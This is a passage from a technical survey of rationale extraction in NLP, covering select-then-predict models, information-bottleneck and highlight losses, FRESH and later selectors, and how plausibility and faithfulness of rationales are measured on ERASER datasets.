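$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[-\log q(y \mid z \odot x)\right] + \beta \sum_j \text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the predictor's average error when it reads only the sentences that the mask $z$ keeps. In the second, $p_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, and $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the designer expects to matter, called the sparsity prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first probability departs from the second:

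$$\text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) = p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\ln\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.2. A sentence with a 20% chance of selection incurs no penalty. Lowering its chance to 1% adds a penalty of 0.18, while raising it to 90% adds 1.15. The selector can therefore rule out a sentence with little penalty, but selecting one confidently lowers the total loss only if it reduces the predictor's error enough to outweigh the larger penalty. Since $\pi$ is the same for every text, the penalty favours a particular average rationale length without requiring it for each text.

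The penalty in Lei and colleagues' selector, by contrast, increases with every word kept, so it always pushes towards an empty rationale. Paranjape and colleagues compared their information-bottleneck loss with a version of that penalty modified to apply only above a target length. On BoolQ, with a target of 20% of sentences, the selector kept 4% with the modified penalty and 22% with the information-bottleneck loss. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, it kept 11% and 26%, respectively.

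To train the selector by gradient descent, Paranjape and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to each sentence's score and converts the result to a value between zero and one. At test time they add no noise, and the selector keeps the highest-scoring sentences up to the share $\pi$.

The table gives token F1 as a percentage. The selector and whole-text figures come from Paranjape and colleagues, and the other two columns are rough estimates. The random column applies the formula above, with $h$ calculated from the whole-text score. The last column gives the highest F1 a selector could achieve at that length, which requires the shorter of the rationale and the highlight to lie entirely inside the longer.

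| Dataset | Sentences kept | Random choice (estimate) | Label-only selector | Whole text | Best possible (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | 20% | 22 | 53.1 | 38.4 | 91 |
| FEVER | 20% | 20 | 42.7 | 33.7 | 99 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 28 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 69 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 20 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 81 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 10 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 48 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 28 |

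The whole-text scores come from a model that reads the full input and offers no rationale, so the entire input was almost certainly scored as the rationale. This fits the share of text that people highlighted, about 17% in MultiRC and 20% in FEVER, which would give whole-text scores of about 30 and 33. The model's 29.1 on MultiRC is therefore no evidence that it can find rationales, but it is a useful baseline for the selector's 24.9. On both MultiRC and Movie Reviews, the selector matched the highlights less well than selecting the entire input would have.

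A fairer comparison is with a random choice of the same length. By these estimates, the selector covers nearly half the distance from chance to the best possible score on BeerAdvocate and over a quarter on FEVER. It covers less than a tenth on MultiRC, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, and does no better than chance on Movie Reviews. The estimates treat every text as average and ignore that the models read at most 512 tokens of a document, but errors of a few points would not change these results much. The modified count penalty did worse on all six datasets, and its score of 21.7 on MultiRC was barely above the estimate for chance.

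These results also somewhat overstate the selector's agreement with human highlights, because Paranjape and colleagues chose the value of $\pi$ that gave the best agreement in the validation data. For BeerAdvocate they used the test data, because no other beer reviews had highlights. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) is stricter on beer reviews and uses the highlights only for the final test.

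BeerAdvocate may have the highest score partly because its highlights are simpler. According to *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, the annotators assigned each sentence to an aspect of the beer, such as its appearance or smell. A selector for the appearance rating can match their highlights by finding the sentences about appearance, whether or not those sentences express an opinion. In MultiRC, a selector has to find several sentences that together answer a question.

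On Evidence Inference, much of the disagreement with human highlights arises before the selector runs. The articles are too long for the model, so Paranjape and colleagues first picked one passage from each article by matching its words with the question's. Only 51.8% of those passages contained any highlighted evidence.

### FRESH and its user study

Earlier attempts had shown that training a selector and a predictor together is difficult. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* introduced FRESH, a system that instead trains separate models one after the other.

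FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts. A scoring method then estimates how important each word was to that classifier, using either its attention weights or its gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word). FRESH keeps only the highest-scoring words, or the single span with the highest total score, and trains a new predictor on these extracts alone. The importance scores don't have to describe the original classifier accurately, because the user gets an explanation of the new predictor, which is given only the extracts.

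Predictions from these extracts were nearly as good as those from full texts. With 30% of each film review, the best version of FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full review. With 20% of each MultiRC text, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.68. With 10% of each Evidence Inference abstract, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.73.

The FRESH paper tested plausibility by asking people to predict labels from the rationales, which avoids the problems of overlap scores. For 100 test examples from each of two datasets, three Mechanical Turk workers chose a label after seeing only the rationale. The table gives the accuracy of their majority choice. With human highlights, it was 99% on Movie Reviews and 87% on MultiRC.

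| Source of the rationale | Movie Reviews, one span | Movie Reviews, separate words | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 88% | 84% | 57% | 66% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% | 69% | 65% |

The film reviews contain so much evidence that people got 84% of the labels right from a random stretch of text. They did eight points better with the text FRESH selected, although with 100 reviews that difference could be luck. On MultiRC, FRESH's advantage over a random span was only four points, well within chance, and people did far better with the human highlights than with either. The workers also found single spans easier to read than separate words, giving them average ratings of 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.1 to 3.6.

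People and the predictor did about equally well with FRESH's MultiRC rationales, at 69% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67. People who read random spans instead did almost as well, so there is little sign that FRESH found the evidence a person would need on MultiRC, although its developers take results like this as a sign that the rationales are reasonably plausible.

### More recent label-only selectors

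Researchers still study label-only selectors because human highlights are expensive to collect. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) describes human annotation as the main bottleneck to wider use of supervised selectors.

In 2021, Guerreiro and Martins trained several label-only selectors on beer and hotel reviews, running each one five times from different random starting points. Their selector, SPECTRA, searches for the highest-scoring mask within a length budget, with a bonus for selecting adjacent words. Its results vary less between runs because it does not sample randomly. They compared it with HardKuma, which samples masks from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones but still permits gradient descent, and with Lei and colleagues' original training method. The table shows mean token F1, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

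| Selector | BeerAdvocate | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
| HardKuma | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Lei and colleagues, one span | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |

The ranking of SPECTRA and HardKuma reverses between the two datasets. HardKuma's range on BeerAdvocate is even more striking, since one run matched the highlights almost perfectly and another did not match them at all.

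In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) address one source of such failures, the private codes that a selector and predictor can develop. They show a beer review in which a trained selector kept only a full stop as evidence for a positive rating, though they admit they cherry-picked the example. They argue that such a code can start by chance. If the selector happens to keep full stops more often in positive reviews, a full stop predicts the label among the selected texts, and further training strengthens the connection.

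Their remedy, called A2I, adds a third model, the attacker. Suppose the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The attacker learns to select text from negative reviews that makes the predictor output "positive", so it selects full stops. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability for the attacker's selections. This reduces the full stop's influence on the prediction until the selector no longer benefits from selecting it. Real praise is harder to exploit because negative reviews contain less of it.

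To show that the problem is real, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review with no incentive to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorized many of the fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor can easily learn from worthless text, but it provides less evidence about how often a working selector and predictor develop a code that carries over to new reviews.

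Liu and colleagues report that A2I significantly outperforms other recent selectors on six text datasets and does at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose language model. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* also reports significant improvements in F1 on BeerAdvocate. Removing two of the predictor's training terms lowered agreement, but it stayed well above that of the competing methods, so the selector's design seems to account for much of the gain. In *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher model's selections and predictions while also trying out its own selections. The designer still has to set a target length. The scores from 2020 and 2021 therefore show where label-only selectors have trouble, but such selectors can score higher.

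### Why agreement is often low

One possible reason is that a label does not determine which passages a person will mark as evidence. If ten remarks in a film review are negative, any of them will lead the predictor to the correct label, so training on labels can't teach the selector to pick the three that a person marked. The Movie Reviews results fit this explanation well. People could usually classify a review from a random span, and FRESH lost almost no accuracy when it discarded 70% of the text.

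On MultiRC, by contrast, the label-only selector missed evidence that would have improved the predictions. Paranjape and colleagues trained one predictor on the human highlights and obtained an F1 of 76.6, compared with 62.1 for the predictor that used their label-only selector. If the selector had found sentences as good as the highlighted ones, the two predictors should have done equally well. The highlights could not have given away the answer, because true and false answers to a question share the same highlight.

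Correlated words, such as "horror" in the film review, can also make the highlighted evidence unnecessary. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' selector on FEVER without highlights. It selected no highlighted words, for a token F1 of zero, yet the predictor reached an F1 of 0.718, perhaps because the wording of a claim offers clues to whether it is true. Paranjape and colleagues found cruder matching in their own system, which judged that a text supported the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking", apparently because the text mentioned forced labour. These cases don't show how much of the overall gap arises because predictors can do without the highlighted evidence.

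Differences in length between the selected text and the human highlights limit how high a selector can score. The highlights in Evidence Inference are so short that a selector that keeps 20% of the sentences could score at most about 28. On BoolQ the limit is about 48. Length explains little of the disagreement on MultiRC or FEVER, where the selector scored 24.9 and 42.7 against limits of about 81 and 99.

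Incomplete highlights also lower the scores. In Movie Reviews, annotators marked all the evidence in the test reviews but only some of it in the validation reviews. The information-bottleneck selector had an IOU F1 of 22.3 on the validation reviews and 39.6 on the test reviews. On the other four ERASER datasets, where the validation and test highlights were more alike, its two scores differed by at most about one point. So incomplete highlights probably made the selector look much worse than it was. But they also lowered the score for keeping all or nearly all of the text, which was higher than the selector's on both sets. A selector that kept practically everything scored 24.2 on the validation reviews, and the whole text scored 47.3 on the test reviews.

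Finally, training can fail. The FRESH paper reports that both Lei and colleagues' selector and HardKuma tended to keep either the whole text or none of it. HardKuma's best run on BeerAdvocate had a token F1 of 0.90, which shows that class labels can be enough to train a selector to find the highlighted sentences. Other runs scored far lower with the same labels, so the labels did not cause the low scores. Without highlights, though, a developer would have trouble telling the good run from the bad ones, because a predictor can be accurate even when the rationale is poor.

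Unstable joint training seems to explain only part of the problem. FRESH never trains the selector and predictor together, and its accuracy was higher and more consistent, but on MultiRC its rationales helped people hardly more than random spans did. The more likely difficulty there is that the underlying classifier doesn't combine sentences well, and a scoring method can't extract good evidence from a classifier that makes little use of it. Even with the full text, Paranjape and colleagues' model scored only 66.8, almost ten points below the predictor that read just the highlights.

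### What low agreement proves

A low score means that the selector chose different words from the annotators. If the score is no better than that of a random selection of the same length, and the highlights are reasonably complete, the selector probably hasn't learned to find what people regard as evidence. That matters if the rationale is supposed to help someone check a label, because a doctor who receives a random tenth of an article, for example, will have to read the rest.

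Low agreement is also some evidence that the selector is bad at its own task. Paranjape and colleagues found that selection methods that agreed better with people also tended to predict more accurately. But the user study on film reviews shows why this is only a tendency. A span that contains none of the highlighted phrases, and so scores zero for agreement, may still be useful evidence because it contains other criticism that makes the label obvious.

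A low agreement score does not show that a rationale is unfaithful. If a selector passes only "horror" to the predictor, its agreement with the human highlight "lacks cohesion" is zero, but the rationale shows that the system judges films by their genre. Training the selector to agree with people would remove this warning sign, whether or not it also made the predictor use better evidence. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran no human experiments in their study of faithfulness because people's judgements of a rationale measure only its plausibility.

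High agreement has a similar limitation. If people highlighted "lacks cohesion", a selector that keeps exactly those words gets a perfect score, even if the predictor responds only to "lacks" and would give the same label to "lacks nothing".

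## What faithfulness means, and what a hard mask guarantees

A rationale can match a human highlight without showing what the predictor relied on, and vice versa. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning).

The review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" can illustrate all four combinations.

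| What the model relied on | Rationale it shows | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lacks cohesion" | "lacks cohesion" | Yes | Yes |
| "horror" | "lacks cohesion" | Yes | No |
| "horror" | "horror" | No | Yes |
| "horror" | "A movie that" | No | No |

A reader who sees only "lacks cohesion" can't tell which of two very different models produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

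They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any short explanation of a large network leaves something out, so anyone looking for a counterexample will find one. It is more useful to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular purpose.

### Why human highlights cannot test faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of explanations nor human-provided correct answers. Some premises of their argument are weaker than others.

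The argument starts from the claim that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This claim is too strong. A researcher could insert a made-up word into every negative training review, confirm that the model now classifies by that word, and so know what a faithful rationale should contain. But she knows this because she built the training data. An annotator who highlights evidence in a review has no such knowledge of the model, so the claim holds for ordinary highlights.

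For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply training examples of faithful explanations. One can reply that a researcher can get them from the model by deleting words, recording how the output changes and training a selector on the results. The supervision for faithfulness would then come from the model's behaviour rather than from human highlights.

Another premise is that a test must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Human highlights support the correct label, so they don't show why a model called the horror film review positive. Testing only correct predictions would not solve the problem, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. This often seems to have happened with the support vector machine that failed on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten film reviews.

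Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of whether explanations help people perform a task. They imagine a system that shows random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the explanations have nothing to do with its reasoning. In a better test, people predict the model's output, right or wrong, from the text and the explanation. The choice of texts still matters, because someone shown "lacks cohesion" as the explanation will correctly predict "negative" even if the model relies on "horror". She will go wrong only on an altered review, such as "A horror movie with great cohesion".

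The best objection to this argument is that agreement with human highlights can be indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a method scores words by their effect on a classifier, has never seen a human highlight, and still picks "lacks cohesion", the most likely reason is that the classifier responds to that phrase. This isn't conclusive, since *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that some scoring methods produce acceptable-looking explanations even for models with random parameters. The inference fails for a selector trained on highlights, because the training already explains the agreement. Training on highlights therefore removes most of the evidence about faithfulness that agreement could have provided.

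### Measuring faithfulness by erasing words

The usual alternative is to change the input and watch the model. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores for this. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $p(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

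$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, and a low sufficiency score, because its confidence hardly drops when the rationale is the only input.

Suppose a predictor reads the whole horror film review and gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. This probability and the others in the table are invented.

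| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lacks cohesion" | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "horror" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Both scores are better for "horror", the word this predictor relies on, than for "lacks cohesion", even though agreement with the human highlight would be zero for "horror" and perfect for "lacks cohesion".

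Real classifiers can show a similar split. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each film review by several methods, removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the scores. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. LIME's ranking, with an AUPRC of 0.280, agreed with human highlights much less than attention weights did and barely more than a random ranking. But LIME had a higher comprehensiveness score, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. This measure somewhat favors LIME, which also works by altering the input.

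The two scores need to be read together. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, describes evidence that is sufficient to reproduce a prediction but not necessary, because the model could have reached the same label from other cues. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "clumsy", either word alone may be enough. Removing "dull" then doesn't change the prediction, even if the model uses both words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they decline to endorse.

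The result also depends on how the score is calculated. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses log-probabilities, which give more weight to drops that end near zero. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the predicted label changes. By that rule, "lacks cohesion" would count as sufficient in the example, since a probability of 0.55 still gives the label "negative".

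### The trouble with erased text

The main objection to both scores is that text with words erased is unlike anything the model saw in training. An erased film review might contain only the word "horror" and five blanks. If the model's confidence drops on such an input, the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of important words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this simple version of the objection isn't good enough. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop, because nothing else changed. Their own objection is that the score may not reflect what the model learned from its data, as people expect it to. For example, a BERT classifier might learn the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's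 importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's blank token, which never appeared in the classifier's training examples. The output for that token depends largely on pretraining, random initial weights and training settings, and every importance score depends on that output.

They then tested how much the method of removal matters by deleting the same random words in five ways, such as cutting them out, substituting the blank token or setting their vectors to zero. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the blank token.

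Their remedy is to train the classifier on erased text as well. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered average accuracy over six datasets by 0.7 points and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased text. It also changed the faithfulness scores substantially. When Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each BoolQ text and kept the best, the average comprehensiveness score was 0.56 for ordinary classifiers and 0.32 for those trained on erased text.

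Training classifiers on erased text can even change the ranking of methods. On SNLI, the sentence pairs underlying e-SNLI, a method called Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20) but a worse one with classifiers trained on erased text (0.31 against 0.27). Some of this may reflect a real difference in behaviour, because a classifier trained on text where "horror" is often erased may learn to use "lacks cohesion" instead. The new scores therefore describe a differently trained model and can't be used to correct the original model's scores.

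Other remedies are partial too. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes softer scores that blank out only part of each word's vector, depending on the word's importance, which makes the altered text less strange. Comparing scores with a random baseline, as Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend, also helps. When they moved a classifier trained on Yelp reviews to film-review sentences, the normalised sufficiency of randomly ranked words, where higher is better, rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so a score of 0.41 on those sentences is not evidence of a good explanation. Researchers can also train a new model on the erased texts, but *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that this model may learn to infer the label from the positions of the missing words.

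### What a hard mask guarantees

A select-then-predict system largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar input because its predictor trains on masked text. Unlike any erasure score, it also guarantees that the predictor did not read the masked words.

The guarantee holds only if the system applies the mask first, so that the predictor computes its vectors from the kept words alone. In models such as BERT, every layer mixes information between words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* explains that a word's vector may then encode information from any other word in the text. If a system runs BERT on the whole review and then keeps only the vectors for "lacks" and "cohesion", those vectors may still contain information about "horror". DeYoung and colleagues also require the selector and predictor to be independent, and the FRESH system meets this condition by training them as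 separate models.

Under these conditions, if two texts look the same after masking, the predictor must treat them the same:

$$z \odot x = z' \odot x' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{pred}(z \odot x) = \text{pred}(z' \odot x')$$

If the selector keeps only the last two words of "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" and "A silent movie that lacks cohesion", the predictor receives the same input for both. It therefore can't use the genre to predict the rating, however strongly the two are correlated.

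The sufficiency score is useless for a predictor that sees only the rationale. Removing the rest of the text leaves its input unchanged, so the score is zero whether or not the rationale is informative. DeYoung and colleagues report only agreement for their hard selectors.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers the dropped words but reveals little about how the predictor uses the kept ones. A selector that keeps the entire review satisfies it. Carton and colleagues put the average human highlight in MultiRC at about 70 tokens, and a predictor that reads such a passage may respond to only two or three of them. A researcher can erase words within the rationale to find out which, but the objection about unfamiliar text applies to that test too.

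The mask also doesn't show how the predictor uses a word. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports signs that Lei and colleagues' selector, when trained on the appearance ratings of beers, had split the colour words into two groups, using some to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. This is harder to spot than a code made of commas and full stops, because a person judging a beer's appearance would highlight colour words too. Such a rationale can be plausible, and the predictor does read it, but a reader would misunderstand why "amber" led to a high rating.

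The reason for the selector's choice is also hidden, which matters most for highlight supervision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned from human highlights, and the word "Iran" is correlated with negative reviews in its training data. The selector decides on "negative" because of "Iran", but people would avoid giving that word as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the selector would have passed something else and the label would have changed.

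The same could happen with a mixed verdict such as "A horror movie that lacks cohesion but has charm". A selector could keep "lacks cohesion" because it read "horror", and keep "has charm" if the word were "comedy" instead. The predictor uses only the phrase it receives, so the guarantee holds, yet the genre determines the label. The highlight loss penalises the selector for keeping "horror" but not for using it to choose between the other phrases. Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a training goal for this reason. It rewards a system for justifying its decision, but the user wants to understand the decision.

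Jethani and colleagues prove a related result for selectors and predictors trained together from labels. They call a feature a control-flow feature if it only determines which other features matter. Their example is a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan and pass on only that scan. The type of scan determines which rule the predictor should apply, so the predictor never needs the troponin level, and a penalty on length favours leaving it out. A doctor who saw the rationale wouldn't learn that troponin had affected the prediction.

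Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label. The selector can no longer influence the decision, but getting the same label is quite a weak test of what the predictor relied on. In the worked example, "lacks cohesion" would pass because the predictor still labels it "negative" with a probability of 0.55, even though removing it lowers the original probability by only 0.05. They claim only that the rationale supports the decision, not that it includes everything the decision was based on.

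### When the mask gives away the label

A mask's pattern carries information in addition to the words it leaves visible. Jethani and colleagues show this on images of handwritten digits with L2X, a system that trains selector and predictor together. The selector could keep only one pixel per image, yet the predictor still identified 96% of the digits. A single pixel's value can't distinguish a three from an eight, but the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

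They also prove that this is the best solution to the training problem when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and the loss penalises every feature kept. The optimal selector then keeps at most one feature. For film reviews, it could encode the label by keeping the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. Highlight supervision normally discourages such codes.

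In e-SNLI, however, the highlights contain a code, because the annotation rules required premise words for entailment and contradiction but banned them for neutral pairs. A selector that reproduces these highlights perfectly leaves the premise empty if and only if the pair is neutral. If the three labels are equally common, a predictor that checks only whether the premise is empty gets every neutral pair right and can guess between the other two labels:

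$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

That is twice the accuracy of blind guessing, and it requires reading none of the words. A predictor can do better by also checking whether the hypothesis contains highlights. Contradiction highlights must include a hypothesis word, while for entailment this is optional. If a share $q$ of entailment highlights include no hypothesis words, the predictor can label those pairs "entailment" and answer "contradiction" whenever both sentences contain highlighted words. Its accuracy is then $(2+q)/3$, or 73% if $q$ is 0.2. Highlight length is another clue, since Carton and colleagues found that highlights cover nearly 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones.

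The selector isn't given a new pair's label, so it has to do part of the classification itself, determining whether the pair is neutral before it can leave the premise empty. In the pair about the woman, the child and the swing, it would have to infer that a woman need not be a mother, then hide "woman" and pass on only "mother" and "daughter". The predictor could output "neutral" because the premise is empty, while the user would think the two visible words were the reason. If the selector misclassifies a contradiction as neutral, the predictor gets a misleading signal and no premise to check it against.

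This suggests another explanation for Carton and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa did significantly better on e-SNLI highlights after training on highlights alone. The model may have adapted to short, broken input, but it would also have learned that an empty premise means "neutral". The experiment can't separate the two effects.

Jacovi and Goldberg measured how much masks reveal in practice. They trained a separate classifier to predict the select-then-predict system's output label from only the zeros and ones of each mask. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent, with gaps where training failed.

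| Dataset | Equal chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (twenty topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

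Almost all the masks revealed something about the label, though far less than the pixel in the digit experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the information. The baseline of equal chance is also too low, because a system that outputs one label more often than the others is easier to predict than that, and the length of a mask reveals the length of the text. FRESH's masks revealed less than those of Lei and colleagues' system on four of the five datasets where both have a result. This may be because FRESH's selector and predictor never train together and so can't develop a code between them. All these systems can be trained without human highlights, and e-SNLI is not among the datasets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a selector's masks reveal when it has learned e-SNLI's highlighting rules.

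A developer could measure that directly by replacing every kept word with the same filler word and checking how often the predictor still outputs the same label. Jethani and colleagues offer a more general check, EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs where each feature is kept or removed by a coin toss, so the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the label. If a system is accurate on its own rationales but the evaluator is not, the rationales probably contain a code. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator is a different model, so its results may not show what the predictor does. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations deliberately built to encode the label can pass the check.

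How much a supervised mask reveals about the answer depends on how people made the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a rationale can honestly serve as a summary for the predictor only if the selector has no access to the final task, and that no current system meets this condition. A selector trained separately on MultiRC highlights would come close, because those highlights are the same for true and false answers, so the training doesn't reward the selector for working out whether an answer is true. Training it on the predictor's errors as well would reward it for doing so.

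## Training a selector to reproduce human highlights

Most systems penalise a selector for departing from a person's highlight by applying binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no predictions, to each word or sentence separately.

### The highlight loss

Let $a_t$ be 1 if the annotator marked token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the selector's probability of keeping that token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

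$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{highlight}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,w\,a_t \ln p_t + (1-a_t)\ln(1-p_t)\Big]$$

where $w$ is an optional extra weight on marked tokens. Only one of the two terms applies to any given token. A marked token adds $-w \ln p_t$, which grows as the selector's probability of keeping it falls. An unmarked token adds $-\ln(1-p_t)$, which grows as that probability rises. The table works this out for a half-trained selector with invented probabilities and $w = 1$.

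| | A | horror | movie | that | lacks | cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selector's probability | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The average is 0.49, and "horror" contributes more than any other word, entirely through the term for unmarked tokens. Without this term, the selector could reduce the loss to zero by keeping every word.

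Some published formulas leave out the term for unhighlighted text. Paranjape and colleagues print only $-a_t \ln p_t$ in their version with highlights, as do Chen, He and colleagues (2022) in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* Chen and colleagues keep the information-bottleneck penalty on length, which discourages selecting everything. Paranjape and colleagues replace that penalty with the highlight term, so their printed objective doesn't penalize selecting extra sentences. Neither paper's appendix adds the missing term. But a printed formula can be shorthand for what the code computes, and Chen and colleagues call theirs a cross-entropy, which normally has both terms. The formulas alone therefore don't establish how either group trained its selector. At test time both systems keep a fixed share of the text, so even a selector that assigns high probabilities everywhere can't keep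 it all.

The weight $w$ matters most when marked tokens are rare. In Evidence Inference, people highlighted about 1.3% of the text, so a selector that drops every word is right about 98.7% of the words. Suppose annotators mark words of a certain kind at a rate $q$, and the selector can't tell the marked ones from the others. The loss is then lowest at

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

which is above 0.5 when $q > 1/(1+w)$. With $w = 1$ the threshold is one half, so the selector drops valid criticism in film reviews if annotators mark only 39% of it. With $w = 2$ the threshold falls to one third, and the selector keeps those phrases.

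Setting $w$ to about 5 for MultiRC and about 74 for Evidence Inference gives marked and unmarked tokens equal total weight. Training on all the marked sentences and only a random sample of the others has a similar effect.

### Pipeline and joint training

A developer can train the selector with this loss on its own or combine it with the loss for the labels. DeYoung and colleagues tried both. Their BERT-to-BERT pipeline, which uses one BERT model as selector and another as predictor, keeps the two apart:

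1. The selector learns to tell highlighted sentences from a random sample of other sentences, drawn afresh for each pass through the data.
2. The predictor learns to output the label from the highlighted passages.
3. At test time, the selector scores every sentence in a new text and passes on the best one.
4. The predictor classifies the text from that sentence.

For CoS-E and e-SNLI, where the highlights are words, the selector scores words instead.

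The weakness is a mismatch between steps 2 and 4. The predictor trains only on passages that people chose, so it never learns how to handle a bad selection. If the selector gives it "The film opened in March", the predictor still has to output "positive" or "negative", and it hasn't been trained to assign low confidence in such cases.

Paranjape and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much performance drops when the pipeline's selections replace human highlights. A predictor trained and tested on human highlights had an F1 of 85.9 on BoolQ and 76.6 on MultiRC, while their rerun of the pipeline had 62.3 and 63.3. Some of the gap arises because the pipeline selects only one sentence, which can't hold a whole MultiRC highlight. Their rerun also scored 7.9 points higher than the published figure on BoolQ and 2.7 lower on FEVER, so small differences between pipelines mean little.

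One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the predictor on the selector's own output, as FRESH does with its extracts. Joint training achieves the same thing continuously:

1. The selector assigns each token a probability and draws a mask.
2. The predictor reads the masked text and outputs a label, which gives the label loss.
3. The highlight loss compares the selector's probabilities with the human highlight.
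4. Training adjusts both models to lower the total, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{highlight}}$.

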